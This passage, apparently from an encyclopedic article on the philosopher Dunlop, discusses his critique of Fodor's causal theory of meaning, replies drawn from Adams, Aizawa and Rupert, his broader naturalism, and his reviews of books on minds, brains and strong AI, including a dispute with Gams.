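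In *Mentalese semantics and the naturalized mind* (2004), Dunlop argued that Fodor's theory presupposes what it is meant to explain, and so fails by its own standards. The abstract does not include the steps of his argument. Several philosophers, including Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, had already made a similar charge in the 1990s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection, a symbol such as HORSE is presumably some pattern of activity in neurons, and Fodor needs to explain why a cow can produce that pattern only because horses can. He cannot answer that HORSE means *horse* and that the person has mistaken the cow for one, because his theory is supposed to use this dependence to explain what HORSE means.

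Adams and Aizawa added that a well-placed electrode could probably produce the same pattern, whether or not horses ever produced it. If so, the second condition is false of HORSE and of nearly every other symbol in the brain.

In 1984 Fodor had made a similar charge against Fred Dretske, who had proposed that a symbol gets its meaning during a period of learning, after which wrong uses count as errors. Fodor objected that a learner who met a cow in the fog during training would have produced the symbol then too, so the training fits *horse or cow in the fog* just as well as *horse*. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach *horse* would be circular, because a theory of meaning has to explain how such intentions can be about horses.

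Fodor would probably reply as he did in *Psychosemantics*, where he held that a theory of meaning needs a reliable connection between symbols and things, whatever mechanism maintains it. The mechanism might even involve the thinker's beliefs, as long as the theory does not mention them. He also claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for meaning, so a symbol could get its meaning in some other way. This reply keeps the conditions, as written, from being circular. But if the only reason to think that HORSE satisfies them is that we already know what HORSE means, they don't explain very much.

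Dunlop's references include a different attempt, published by Robert Rupert in 1999. Rupert proposed that a symbol for a natural kind, such as an animal species, means the kind that most efficiently causes it. If someone's symbol occurs in four of six encounters with one kind of animal and in all three encounters with another, it means the second kind, even though the first has caused it more often. But according to the encyclopedia, a child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig, and the child's symbol for pigs would then mean the question. The encyclopedia also reports that no causal theory has won general agreement, and that these theories repeatedly risk relying on meaning without acknowledging it. This supports Dunlop's pessimism about Fodor's project, although someone may yet find a theory that works.

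### A broader naturalism

Dunlop concluded that the "ontological commitments of intentional psychology" survive within a broader naturalism than Fodor's. Intentional psychology explains what people do by what they believe and want, as when we say that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Its ontological commitments are the things that must exist if such explanations are true, in this case her belief and her desire. Dunlop therefore disagreed with Paul Churchland, at least about whether beliefs and desires exist. Churchland had argued in 1981 that they belong to a stagnant folk theory, which science should discard.

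Naturalism is the view that minds belong to the natural world. Fodor thought that this required non-mental conditions for intentionality, and Dunlop evidently did not. What he put in their place is less clear. He may have used supervenience, the subject of his 1983 paper on Kim, but the abstract does not mention it.

Fodor could fairly ask how the content of a belief makes someone's arm reach for an umbrella if that content is not really something else, and a broader naturalism needs an answer. But Dunlop could have found some support in "Special Sciences" (1974), where Fodor argued that economists can have laws about money although coins, notes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common. If economics is respectable without a physical definition of money, psychology might be respectable without a physical definition of belief. Fodor would reply that money depends on what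 people think, and thought cannot depend on itself in that way. This seems to me the harder problem for Dunlop, since appeals to other sciences will not solve it.

### Book reviews

Dunlop also reviewed several books on minds and brains, including William Calvin's *How Brains Think* in 1999. His review of *Mind Versus Computer: Were Dreyfus and Winograd Right?*, a 1997 collection edited by M. Gams, M. Paprzycki and X. Wu, led to a dispute (Dunlop 2000). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Terry Winograd had both argued against strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. *A Debate on Strong AI* (Marciszewski 1998) lists Matjaž Gams among the contributors who thought strong AI was wrong.

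The contributors did not all agree. According to the chapter summaries in *Mind Versus Computer, Were Dreyfus and Winograd Right?*, G. Caplain argued that no computational model of the mind is possible and ended with a "weak dualism". D. Bojadžiev held that Gödel's theorems, which concern the limits of formal systems, apply equally to minds and computers. The physicist Roger Penrose had used the theorems to argue that minds can do more than computers.

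Gams (2002), in *The Turing machine may not be the universal machine*, answered Dunlop's review in the same journal. The question was whether a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealized computer, could serve as a model of the mind. Gams wrote that readers who find such questions irrelevant, perhaps because they think the subject exhausted, need not read the book, and that those who find them relevant perhaps need not read Dunlop's review. Gams evidently thought Dunlop had been too dismissive. But Dunlop published his paper on Searle in the same year as the review and his paper on Fodor four years later, so he can hardly have thought the whole subject exhausted.

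Dunlop's last two listed reviews, both in the online journal *Essays in Philosophy*, are of books on consciousness. In 2003 he reviewed John Perry's *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*. Gertler (2002) describes Perry's main aim as defending type physicalism, the view that each type of mental state is a type of physical state, against the leading arguments for dualism. In June 2006 Dunlop reviewed Daniel Dennett's *Sweet Dreams*, whose title refers to philosophers' illusions about consciousness. He had reprinted Dennett's essay on dreaming almost thirty years earlier.
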